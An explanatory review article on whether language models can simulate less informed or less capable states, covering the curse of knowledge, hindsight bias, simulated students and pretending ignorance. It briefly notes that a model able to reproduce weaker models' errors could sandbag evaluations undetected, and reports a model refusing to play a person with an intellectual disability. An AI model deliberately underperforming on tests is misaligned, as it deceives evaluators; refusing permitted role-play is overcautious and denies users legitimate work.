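# Can language models accurately model their own earlier or less capable states?

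## What counts as modelling an earlier or weaker state

For a large language model, modelling an earlier or weaker state means working out what a less informed or less able system would know, say or get wrong. That system may be a schoolchild, a smaller model, or the same model at an earlier point, and its condition is called the *target state*. People find it hard to set aside what they know when judging what someone who knows less would think or do, a difficulty psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Developers now use language models to play pupils for trainee teachers and to grade other models' output, and the models may have the same difficulty with these tasks.

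A language model consists mainly of its *weights*, a very large set of numbers that determine what text it produces for a given input, called the *prompt*. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, over an enormous body of text. A model can therefore hold a fact in its weights or in its prompt. Removing a fact from the weights is much harder than deleting it from the prompt, which a user can do in a second.

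A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data includes little or no text. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights that developers save during training. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes its purpose as adapting a model to a specific task or making it more useful in general. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. When those steps are visible, an observer can sometimes see whether a model found the right answer before giving a wrong one.

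The question affects how far to trust self-reports, because a model that describes how training changed it may be describing a real earlier state or making up a plausible one. It also matters for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. If a strong model could reproduce a weak model's mistakes exactly, nothing in its answers would show that it was sandbagging. The question also matters for supervision, where a stronger model checks a weaker one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers as the key for marking others, and found that each judge overrated the models less accurate than itself, because a mistake that both made counted as correct.

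### Five target states

"Earlier" and "less capable" cover conditions that have little in common:

- the same model without one fact in its prompt
- the same model before a certain date, with no knowledge of later events
- the same model with earlier weights, that is, a checkpoint
- a lower ability level, such as a weak reader or a beginner at chess, with no particular individual in view
- one particular weaker model

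Earlier or weaker states differ most in how anyone can check the model's account of them. A missing fact is easy to check, because the experimenter can delete the fact and ask again. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, did this with 65 yes-or-no decisions on matters such as loans and promotions. They told a model to decide as if it did not know the applicant's race and gender (*simulated ignorance*), then compared its answer with the same model's answer to a prompt that never mentioned them (*true ignorance*). The second answer shows exactly what the model would decide without the information, in every case. Experiments on people can't do this, because people can't unlearn what they know about an applicant before deciding again.

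Deleting information can't recreate a model's state before a given date, because the later events are in its weights. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) instead tests whether models can pretend not to know those events, using nine models and 470 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The prompt told each model to pretend that its knowledge ended before any of the questions were resolved. If the pretence worked, a model should have done equally well on questions resolved before its real cutoff, whose outcomes it might have seen in training, and on questions resolved afterwards, whose outcomes it could not have seen. This check is indirect because the two groups contain different questions, and one group could be harder.

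Researchers can check a model's description of its earlier weights against an earlier checkpoint, provided that the developer kept it and lets others run it. But the earlier checkpoint differs from the present model in facts, skills, tone and what it refuses to do, so a model that correctly leaves out a few facts has not described the earlier one.

A lower ability level is the vaguest target, because it fits many people who fail in different ways. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 42 models to answer Cambridge English tests as a lower-, medium- or higher-proficiency test-taker, using statistics from real test-takers as the comparison. The target is more definite in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, where Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated pupils that each had a written profile.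 The profile of a third-grader learning subtraction, for example, describes what the child has mastered, which misconceptions the child holds, and where the child's reasoning stops. They call it competence leakage when a simulated pupil shows knowledge or insight beyond its profile.

When the target is one particular weaker model, the experimenter can again run it to check the prediction. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports such a test, in which a trained predictor had to forecast whether other models would answer questions correctly. One of them was the small Phi-3-mini, whose record was not used to train the predictor. A predictor can succeed at this without setting aside any of its own knowledge. It can learn from past results that small models tend to fail on long calculations, yet it may still be very bad at ignoring a fact in its own prompt.

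### Describing, predicting, acting

For any target, a model may have to describe what the target knows ("this child has not yet met regrouping"), predict its answers ("she will choose B"), or answer as the target would, by choosing B. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared two such roles in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* As an observer, a model saw a question with its correct answer and estimated how hard students would find it. As an actor, it was told to be a weak, average or strong student and took the test without seeing the answers.

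Estimating what students find hard and acting as a student can give quite different results. On reading and writing questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.38 between GPT-5's difficulty estimates and the difficulty for real students. (A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match, from −1 for exactly reversed, through 0 for no relation, to 1 for identical.) The model therefore had some information about what students find hard, but its scores showed no sign of this when it acted as a weak student. It scored 97.8% on the same test in that role and 97.6% with no role.

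### Unable or unwilling

A score like that has two possible explanations. The model may be unable to work out which questions a weak student would miss, or to keep its own knowledge from determining the answer. Or it may be able to do both, but training has left it with a tendency to give correct and helpful answers that a one-line instruction does not overcome. "Unwilling" is shorthand for that tendency and does not assume that the model has wishes.

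Li and colleagues conflate the two readings. They write that the models' objective of being correct overrides the instruction, which is unwillingness, and that the models cannot "unsee" the right answers, which is inability. Their experiment cannot separate the two because it used only brief instructions with no examples of real student errors, a limit they acknowledge.

Chen and colleagues deliberately kept their descriptions of proficiency short. They note that a richer prompt could lower accuracy more directly, but the errors would then come partly from whoever wrote the prompt. For example, a model told to "get the inference questions wrong" could comply without knowing where a weak reader errs.

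Still, failure under one prompt is poor evidence of inability. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) ran classic memory experiments on people and models. The models remembered more than people did, even when instructed to imitate them. Better prompting, and a compactor that condenses what the model has read, produced more human-like forgetting. The gain from prompting suggests that some of the initial failure was not due to inability. The compactor is weaker evidence of this because it takes information away from the model, which makes the model's ignorance less simulated and more real.

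Xu and colleagues returned to moments when a simulated pupil had shown too much competence and repeated the teacher's question. In the subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat broke its profile in 61.7% of trials when it received the question alone and in 88.3% when the original conversation came first. This difference also suggests that the model's failures to stay in role are not simply due to inability. Some of the gap comes from the selection of cases, because GPT-5.3-chat had produced the original failures in conversation, but most of the other model configurations showed a similar pattern.

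Fine-tuning on real errors can weaken a model's tendency to answer correctly more than prompting can. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained separate simulators of 30 individual chess players. The simulators chose the player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 prompted to imitate the player. This difference can't be attributed solely to weakening that tendency, because the training also taught the simulators a lot about how the players play.

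### Three grades of accuracy

An imitation can match its target in the overall score, in the *item profile* (which questions the target gets right and which wrong), or in the individual answers, including which wrong option the target picks. An imitation that matches every answer also matches the item profile and the score, but one that matches the score may still get different questions right.

The Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing, makes the gap between score and profile easy to see. It gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question, or item, one number for difficulty, on a common scale:

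P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Only the difference counts. When ability equals difficulty the chance of success is one half, and each further unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Take a weak target with ability 0, an imitator that errs at random half the time, and a strong model with ability 3 that is not pretending at all:

| Item difficulty | Weak target | Random imitator | Strong model |
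|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The random imitator matches the target's score exactly, but it gets half of both the easy and the hard questions right, while the target nearly always gets the easy ones right. To do better, the strong model has to lower its success rate by 0.11 on the easy questions and by 0.61 on the hard ones. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that simulated students' errors should follow from a defined state of learning and not from chance.

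To model a weaker target, a model needs to know what the target finds hard, and its own experience may not help much. In the medical licensing questions that Li and colleagues used, 70.4% of the items in the hardest third for human candidates were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. Such results give a model almost no information about which of these items people fail.

Besides correlation, the usual measure of a predicted profile is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a predictor rates a random item the target misses as harder than a random item the target gets right, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Rank correlation and AUROC both depend only on the order of the ratings. A model can therefore score perfectly on either while rating every question much too easy, and the stronger models in the study by Li and colleagues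 consistently underestimated difficulty.

Raw overlap between two sets of answers is also misleading, because some of it occurs by chance. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and the target and the imitator each miss 50 at random. The chance that both miss a given question is 0.5 × 0.5, so they share about 25 misses. If each picks at random among the three wrong options, they choose the same one a third of the time, which gives about 8 identical wrong answers. Chance can also easily move the number of shared misses up or down by five.

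Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for chance agreement when they compare the errors of people and image-recognition systems. They first calculate how often two systems with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would both be right or both be wrong if their errors were independent, which is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). They then subtract this from the observed rate of agreement and divide by the largest difference possible. The result, κ (kappa), is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both systems are right and wrong on the same items. At high accuracy, chance can explain most of the observed agreement. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two observers, each 95% accurate, who agree on 90.5% of items even though their errors are independent.

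In the 100-question example, κ is 0. If the questions instead divide evenly among the three difficulties in the table, and the target and imitator both follow the rates in the weak target's column, still independently of each other, they share about 35 misses and κ rises to about 0.39. This is roughly the highest κ an imitator can reach in this example from knowledge of difficulty alone. To score reliably higher, it needs information about this target's own peculiarities.

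For individual answers, the 8 matches expected by chance are too low a baseline. Kim and colleagues found that, on a leaderboard of 71 models with four-option questions, two models chose the same wrong option in about 60% of the cases where both were wrong. At that rate, 25 shared misses yield 15 identical wrong answers with no attempt at imitation. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) rejects the flat one-third baseline because models tend to choose certain answer positions, whatever the question. A fairer comparison is with a model of the same accuracy that is not imitating another model.

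Matching the wrong answers of test-takers as a whole is also easier than matching those of the weaker ones. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.315 between how often models chose each wrong option and how often people did. The correlation was 0.086 for how sharply each wrong option separated weak from strong test-takers.

Better agreement with individual answers also does not guarantee a better match to the overall distribution. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 Americans had answered two survey questions about vaccines. On the question about federal oversight of vaccine safety, a more formal style of prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individual respondents by 0.046, measured by a version of κ that gives credit for near misses, but made its overall distribution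 of answers fit the real one worse. The gain in agreement came from a change in the average and spread of the predictions, while the mean squared error rose slightly.

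## The curse of knowledge in people

The curse of knowledge affects people's judgments of others who know less, as when a teacher expects pupils to find fractions obvious. *Hindsight bias* is a similar error about oneself. Once people know an outcome, they overestimate how likely they thought it was beforehand, or how likely they would have thought it was. For example, a voter who learns who won an election may wrongly recall having expected that result.

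Psychologists measure hindsight bias in two ways. In a memory design, people make a prediction, learn the outcome and then try to recall what they predicted. In a hypothetical design, they learn the outcome first and then say what they would have predicted without knowing it. In the memory design, the experimenter can check each answer against the person's original prediction. The hypothetical design has no original prediction, so the experimenter has to compare the answers with those of other people who did not know the outcome.

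It isn't clear whether hindsight bias and the curse of knowledge are the same weakness. *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning From Preschool to Old Age* (2021) reports that people showed both hindsight bias and errors about others' false beliefs throughout life, but that the two did not correlate. But false-belief tasks capture only one form of the curse of knowledge, and in some experiments people make nearly the same error about themselves as about others.

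### Judging in hindsight

Baruch Fischhoff ran the best-known of these experiments in the 1970s, and *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003) reprints his original 1975 paper. Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Each of the other four groups also read a final sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four received false information. Among English-speaking students, those who had read no outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, and those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events. In every one, students who had read an outcome gave it a higher probability than those who had read none, by an average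 of 10.8 percentage points.

That result alone is not an error, since the fact that something happened can be evidence that it was likely. In one of the next two experiments, 80 students read an outcome and had to answer as they would have if they had not known it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than did students who really did not know it. In the other, 94 students had to guess the answers of fellow students who did not know the outcome, and the gap was 8.7 points. Neither gap was significantly smaller than the original 10.8 points. Fischhoff suggests that people answer for others like themselves by asking what they would have thought in the same position, which would explain why the two gaps were so similar.

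Knowing the outcome also changed how students read the description. Those who had read of a British victory gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats, and those who had read of a Gurka victory gave it slightly less. Students who were trying to ignore the outcome believed they would have weighed the facts this way without it. Reasoning like someone who doesn't know the outcome is therefore harder than leaving out one fact, because knowing the outcome has already changed how one interprets the facts that person does have.

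Fischhoff also describes a study that tested how well people remembered their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

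A replication database, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments. Chen et al. (2021) succeeded with 890 participants, finding an effect of d = 0.60 in the version where people answer as if they did not know the outcome. (Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.) Pinto (2024) found no significant difference, but a small sample can give that result even when the effect is real. Seda et al. (2025) concluded more firmly that the original experiment has low replicability.

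### Paying people to ignore what they know

The curse of knowledge got its name in economics, where theorists had assumed that well-informed buyers and sellers could work out what less-informed ones would think. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, state the assumption formally. Let X be the quantity to forecast, I₀ what the less-informed person knows, and I₁ what the better-informed person knows, which includes everything in I₀. The less-informed person's best forecast is E(X | I₀), the expected value of X given I₀. Someone who knows I₁ and has to predict that forecast should also answer E(X | I₀), because the extra information has no bearing on it. The curse of knowledge pulls the answer towards the better-informed forecast:

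predicted forecast = w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀)

If w is 0, there is no bias, and if w is 1, the person assumes everyone else is as well informed as they are. Suppose people who have not seen a company's results expect earnings of $3.00 a share, and the true figure is $4.00. Someone who knows the true figure and guesses that the others expect $3.40 has a w of 0.4.

To measure w, Camerer and colleagues had 51 business students predict eight companies' 1980 earnings from analysts' reports. Two groups of nine other students saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and traded an asset that paid out the original students' average prediction. To price the asset correctly, the traders had to ignore the actual earnings. Prices settled between the average prediction and the actual earnings.

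Another 32 students made the same guesses individually and earned a dollar for each guess within 10% of the right answer. They showed the bias too, and the 13 who learned the right answer after every guess did no better than the rest. This experiment shows that small payments do not remove the bias, but not whether they reduce it, because all 32 students could earn money. Another 31 students, who had not seen the actual earnings, guessed the first group's prediction without systematic error. This is good evidence that knowing the earnings caused the bias.

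Camerer and colleagues found that judgments made after trading in a market showed about half as much bias as individual judgments. The less biased traders were slightly more active, so the others may have learned from their bids and offers. Someone working alone could not be corrected this way.

### What children say they used to think

One task for young children resembles asking a model what it used to believe. An adult shows a child a closed tube of Smarties sweets and asks what is inside. The child says "Smarties". The adult opens the tube, which contains pencils, closes it again and asks what the child thought was inside before it was opened. About 70% of three-year-olds answer "pencils".

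Gopnik and Astington studied errors of this kind in 1988. Gopnik later argued, in *How we know our minds*, that many three-year-olds are wrong about mental states they were in moments earlier and have similar trouble with other people's, and that they improve at both at about the age of four. If children knew their own minds directly and inferred what others think, we would expect them to do better on their own states. Gopnik concluded that knowledge of one's own mind is less direct than it feels. Nichols and Stich (2004), in *Reading One's Own Mind*, defend special access to one's own mental states against this argument. The Smarties task is weak evidence about present states, because a child could know directly what she thinks now and still have to reconstruct what she thought before.

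In *Children Are Cursed*, Birch and Bloom attribute part of young children's difficulty with false beliefs to the curse of knowledge. They asked three- to five-year-olds what another person knew, and the younger children were more biased by their own knowledge. The children showed this bias only when they knew more than the other person, whereas a child who assumed that everyone has the same thoughts would also make mistakes when she knew less.

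Adults pass such tasks easily, so Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, used a more sensitive measure. In their story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container, one of four, and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four, so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants then estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. Those who knew the violin was in the red container gave that container 34%, compared with 23% among those who didn't know where the violin was. Participants who knew it was in a purple container, a less plausible place for Vicki to look, showed no significant bias.

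In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the experiment seven times with about 3,000 people in all and found a smaller effect. Their combined estimate was d = 0.20, compared with 0.47 in the original study. With about 50 people per condition, the original study had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.20. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt also question whether the measure captures bias towards one's own knowledge at all, because in two of the seven experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container also rated the red one higher than people who did not know where it was.

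O'Connor, Lucas and Riggs (2023), in *Rethinking Egocentric Bias*, found no bias with a different method. Participants used a mouse to indicate where a woman thought her keys were, while software recorded whether the pointer drifted towards where the participants knew the keys were. In three experiments, the pointer showed no extra drift in that direction when the woman's belief was false.

These results are consistent with Fischhoff's if the size of the bias depends on what people have to work out. People can work out Vicki's belief from the simple rule that she thinks the violin is where she left it, but they have no such rule for the probability that a student in 1975 would have assigned to a Gurka victory. The two lines of research also use different measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

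### Two explanations

One explanation, called anchoring and adjustment, is that people start from their own knowledge and adjust too little for what the other person doesn't know. It predicts that people rely too much on their own experience, and more so as they learn. It also predicts that anything that reduces this reliance will improve their estimates.

The other explanation is that learning removes the cues that show what is hard. Someone who has never studied a set of trivia questions can judge their difficulty from which ones she gets right and how long she takes. Once she has learned all the answers, she answers every question quickly and easily, so she can no longer tell from her own performance which ones are hard. If this is the problem, relying less on her own experience won't help unless she has a better way to judge difficulty.

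Tullis and Feder (2022) tested both explanations in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*. They separate *calibration*, whether estimates are too high or too low on average, from *resolution*, how well estimates distinguish easy questions from hard ones. Calibration therefore concerns the target state's overall score, and resolution concerns its item profile.

In the first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated what percentage of other students would know each one without studying it. They did this three times. Their accuracy rose from 43% to 88%. Their average estimate rose from 53% to 57%, although only 44% of a separate group's answers had been correct. The correlation between their estimates and the real difficulty of the questions fell from 0.55 to 0.49. Both calibration and resolution therefore got slightly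 worse.

The students relied too heavily on their own experience in the first round, and this reliance then fell faster than its value as a guide to difficulty. That contradicts anchoring and adjustment, which predicts that they would rely on their experience more as they learned. The second experiment is evidence against the other explanation too. When students never saw the correct answers, they learned nothing and their own performance remained a valid guide, yet resolution still fell over the three rounds. Repetition by itself seems to make estimates noisier. Students had better resolution on questions whose answers they had seen, probably because the familiarity or obscurity of an answer is a clue to difficulty.

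The fourth experiment manipulated reliance directly. The 352 participants first studied some answers up to three times and others not at all, which made their own knowledge a poor guide to what novices knew. Half of them then answered each question just before estimating its difficulty for others, which drew attention to their own knowledge. The other half made all their estimates first. Tullis and Feder calculated how strongly each participant's own accuracy and speed predicted the estimates (reliance) and how strongly they predicted real difficulty (validity):

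| | Answered first | Estimated first |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on own performance | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Validity of own performance | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Resolution | 0.48 | 0.47 |

People's resolution did not improve when they relied less on their own knowledge. Tullis and Feder conclude that the main problem is a lack of good cues, and this is the better-supported explanation for errors in the item profile. But the test was fairly weak. The manipulation closed only a little over a third of the gap between reliance and validity, and reliance remained well above validity in both groups, so a larger reduction might have helped. For calibration, Tullis and Feder say their data can't distinguish between the explanations. People who estimated first overestimated slightly less on the answers they had studied most, as would be expected from anchoring.

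### Pretending not to know

People do much better when they act out ignorance in a game. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation* (Mazor, Firestone and Phillips, 2026), 500 adults played Battleship, searching a grid for hidden ships, and 501 played Hangman, guessing a hidden word letter by letter. Everyone played five normal games and five with the solution visible, where they earned a bonus for playing as they would have if they couldn't see it.

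Pretenders took almost as many guesses as real players in Battleship, and about one more in Hangman. Twenty Battleship players found every ship without a miss, and the researchers left them out of the later analyses. In Hangman, the words that took real players more wrong guesses also took pretenders more, with a rank correlation of 0.97, which is a very close match to the item profile. But the 0.97 is based on the median results of hundreds of people, so individual errors largely cancel out, whereas the correlations of about 0.5 in the trivia experiments are averages of individual participants' scores.

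The pretenders' wrong guesses also made sense given what they were supposed to know. After hitting both cells of a two-cell boat, real players who had not yet found the three-cell submarine checked the next cell 52% of the time, in case the boat was the submarine. Real players who had already found the submarine did this 4% of the time. The figures for pretenders were 22% and 4%, so they made the check in the right situation but less often than real players. Like real players, they slowed down after a hit and took longest when they were pretending to be moderately uncertain.

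The differences were consistent, however:

| | Did not know | Pretended not to know |
|---|---|---|
| Battleship: guesses per game | 16.05 | 15.83 |
| Hangman: wrong letters per game | 1.94 | 2.80 |
| Battleship: variation in misses between a player's games (SD) | 2.60 | 1.61 |
| Hangman: variation in misses between a player's games (SD) | 2.65 | 1.53 |
| Battleship: extra time taken over a miss | 109 ms | 293 ms |

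Pretenders produced too many average games and too few lucky or unlucky ones. They often opened different games with the same guesses, and in Hangman they overused common letters such as E and T whatever the board showed. In Battleship they also exaggerated the difference in timing between hits and misses. Clinicians look for similar exaggeration when they suspect a patient is feigning a poor test result. A simple statistical classifier picked the pretender from a pair of Battleship games 72% of the time, while human judges did so 51% of the time, no better than chance.

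The clearest failure came when players took over a half-finished Hangman game showing the fruit "_A_A_A". Of those who did not know the answer, 90% guessed B or N, the missing letters of BANANA. Among players pretending not to know it, 78% did so when the word was BANANA, but only 29% when it was PAPAYA. Many in the PAPAYA group avoided P, apparently aware that the word would be hard to guess, but they did not realise that BANANA would have come to mind first.

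Mazor and colleagues conclude that pretenders run a simplified model of their own decision-making, rather than suppressing the solution and then playing normally. If suppression sometimes failed, games should be more varied, because players would use different parts of what they knew each time, but the pretenders' games were more alike. Few players reported suppressing what they knew, and the solution stayed in view throughout. The researchers can't fully rule out suppression.

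They also suggest why BANANA was so difficult. In Battleship, a pretender can use the rules and the visible board to work out where ships could still be and make a sensible guess. In Hangman, a player also needs words to come to mind, and people have little insight into how that happens. This would explain why people can imitate ignorance well when they can reason their way to the ignorant answer, and badly when the answer depends on what would have occurred to them.

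### Without memory of particular events

People have episodic memory, the memory of particular events in their own past. A language model has no direct equivalent. Training changes its weights without giving it a dated record of what it would have answered before, and it can refer to an earlier conversation only if the text is in its prompt or a developer has given it access.

Much of the human pattern does not depend on episodic memory. Fischhoff's students judged events on which they had never held an earlier opinion, and the traders predicted other people's forecasts. A model could make the same error if an outcome in its prompt changed how it weighed the rest of the evidence. A system can also lose the cues to difficulty without relying on memory, because nearly everything is easy for it. A strong model taking a school test is much like a student who has learned all the answers. A model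 could also imitate ignorance in the same stereotyped way as the pretenders if it represents less informed people too simply.

Language models are less likely to show the distorted recall found in the Nixon study. A model can reread its earlier prediction if it is in the prompt, and otherwise has no memory of the prediction to distort. In the Smarties task, a model in the child's role can likewise reread its first answer, as long as that part of the conversation is still in the prompt. But a model asked what it believed before further training has to reconstruct the answer.

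Episodic memory may also protect people from the curse of knowledge. Tullis and Feder suggest that their participants could discount their new knowledge because they remembered learning it in the experiment. They expect more bias when people forget where they learned something, because it is then harder for people to tell which parts of their knowledge others share. A language model usually can't recall learning a particular fact, so for most of its knowledge it lacks this cue to what a less informed person wouldn't know.

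## Arguments for and against expecting the ability in language models

Language models learn by predicting text from an enormous number of writers. One argument for expecting the ability is that this training should make them good at writing as someone less able or less informed. The opposing argument is that a prompt does not remove anything a model has learned, so its knowledge will affect its answers whatever the instructions.

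### The argument for

The argument for expecting the ability draws on the "simulators" account of language models, which a pseudonymous writer called Janus published in September 2022, just before ChatGPT, as Astral Codex Ten notes. On this account, a language model resembles a set of physical laws, and the characters in its text resemble objects that move according to those laws. The model's own ability limits how capable a character can be, but not how incapable. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe chatbots in similar terms but recommend moving between several metaphors. For weaker target states, the argument runs as follows:

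1. Training text comes from writers of every level.
2. Predicting this text well requires inferring the writer's level.
3. The later training that turns a model into an assistant leaves that capacity usable.
4. A model can therefore write as a weaker agent.

Training text includes writers of every level, but not in equal numbers. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that published writing over-represents elites. A ten-year-old's wrong answers to a reading test rarely reach the web. A model might not need examples of such answers, because it can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about tests. This is plausible for broad traits of ten-year-olds, such as writing short sentences, but less plausible for which questions they get wrong, since few texts record that.

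Training favours a model that infers the writer's level, because this helps it predict the writer's mistakes. The penalty for each prediction is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually came next. Suppose half the sums in the training text come from children, who get 40% of them wrong, and half from adults, who get 2% wrong. Counting only whether each answer is right or wrong, a model that can distinguish the two groups has an average penalty of 0.56 bits per sum. The average is 0.74 bits for a model that predicts a 21% error rate for everyone, and 1.21 bits for one that predicts the adult error rate for everyone.

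Direct evidence of this comes from chess. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small language model on 16 million online games, written as strings of moves such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The model was trained only to predict the next character, without being given the rules. Karvonen then used a *linear probe* to look for the players' skill ratings in the model's internal activity.

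At each layer, this activity consists of 512 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and uses the totals to choose between categories. Karvonen set the weights using games with known ratings and tested the probe on other games. A weighted sum is too simple to work out chess skill on its own, so a successful probe shows that the model has already done most of the computation. The probe distinguished games where White was rated below 1550 from those where White was rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on an untrained network with random weights was 69.3% accurate, so the moves alone contain some of the information needed, but training added a good deal.

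A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Karvonen also changed the model's activity directly. Karvonen computed a "skill vector" by taking the average activity in 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average in 2,000 games by weak players. Subtracting this vector while the model played cut its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%, although over 98% of its moves remained legal. This is good evidence that the model's estimate of skill affects its play, but it does not show that the weakened model makes the same mistakes as weak human players, because a win rate measures only the overall score.

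Chess is also a favourable case, since skill affects almost every move. Evidence from ordinary writing is thinner. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, Janus reports asking a version of GPT-4 without assistant training who wrote each of two online comments. It gave the correct author a probability of about 92% for one comment and 6% for the other. Another commenter replied that the first was easy because its author had posted over 11,000 comments on the site. Recognising a prolific writer is also a different task from judging how much a stranger knows.

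The premise about later training is the most doubtful of the three. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had OpenAI models complete the records of experiments with invented participants. The larger models reproduced three classic findings better than the smaller ones. In the fourth experiment, the simulated people estimated ten quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. With the most advanced model in the main comparison, most of the simulated people answered all ten exactly right.

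Aher and colleagues called this *hyper-accuracy*. The earlier models they tested did not show it, and they suspected that the cause was the "alignment" training that makes models more truthful. But the newer models were also larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of size. GPT-4 made the same kind of error in a story about a five-year-old who wonders how long it would take to drive to the moon. The child uses a distance of 238,900 miles and a speed of 60 miles an hour, counts on her fingers and toes, and gets the correct answer of 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

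Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones show similar distortions. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested models that answered as specific real people. In one guessing task, every model chose the option with the best odds, but only 30% of people did. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 known effects of human bias. Later training can also make a model refuse to play a less capable character. According to *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), one model sometimes refused to write as a person with an intellectual disability, citing rules against stereotyping vulnerable groups.

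These failures may reflect a strong default rather than a lost capacity. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes shifting Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity away from its usual assistant character. When a user asked the model whether it was a language model while it was playing an engineer, the unmodified version replied that it was both an engineer and a language model, while the modified version denied being a language model. Later training had evidently not erased the ability to take on a role more fully. But a model can deny being an AI without losing any knowledge, so this result is not evidence about whether models can imitate ignorance.

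### The argument against

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. A prompt cannot remove knowledge from a model's weights.
2. That knowledge influences the answer whether or not the answer mentions it.
3. Instructions govern what a model says, not what it knows.

If all three are true, a model that plays a less informed person still answers as a well-informed system, and its answers should differ from those of someone who really doesn't know.

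A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, but it can change which knowledge the model retrieves. The best-known early evidence comes from *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024), which reports 1,296 conversations in which GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4 played a child aged one to six. In one task, Maxi's mother moves his chocolate from a cupboard to a drawer while he is out, and the simulated child has to say where Maxi will look. Most real children answer correctly from about age four.

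Some prompts gave the simulated child's age, and others began with about 100 lines of real conversation with a child of that age. Overall, the simulated children gave more correct answers and used more complex language as their age rose, but GPT-4 did well on the Maxi task even when simulating a one-year-old. In their discussion, the researchers rate the real conversations as the most effective kind of prompt, but in their abstract they single them out as a condition in which GPT-4 was too accurate.

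It is hard to tell how much ability the models were holding back. Milička and colleagues think the training data plausibly included these well-known tasks, so a model could have recalled textbook descriptions of each age. In one conversation, the simulated two-year-old correctly answered "Cupboard!", and the model added a note presenting this as a typical two-year-old's mistake. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) calls the title of Milička and colleagues' paper a shortcut for a more careful claim, that models can simulate characters with various abilities. That claim does not require the model's own ability to fall.

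A newer study with far more data found a much weaker effect of age prompts. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used the answers of 2,359 Norwegian pupils to 750 reading-comprehension questions. They told models to answer as a typical ten- or eleven-year-old, who might sometimes be wrong. The real pupils averaged 68.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% with this prompt. The study used older children and a different task, so it is not a strict replication, but its questions are much less likely to have a famous childish answer that a model could recall.

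Balog and Bakken then took information away. The model first wrote down at most four facts from the text, and then had to answer from those facts alone. The table compares the results for GPT-5.4:

| | Gap from pupils' average score (points) | Correlation with pupils' question difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 28.7 | 0.26 |
| Four facts from the text | 12.9 | 0.22 |
| Two facts chosen for each question | 27.1 | 0.40 |
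| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.41 |
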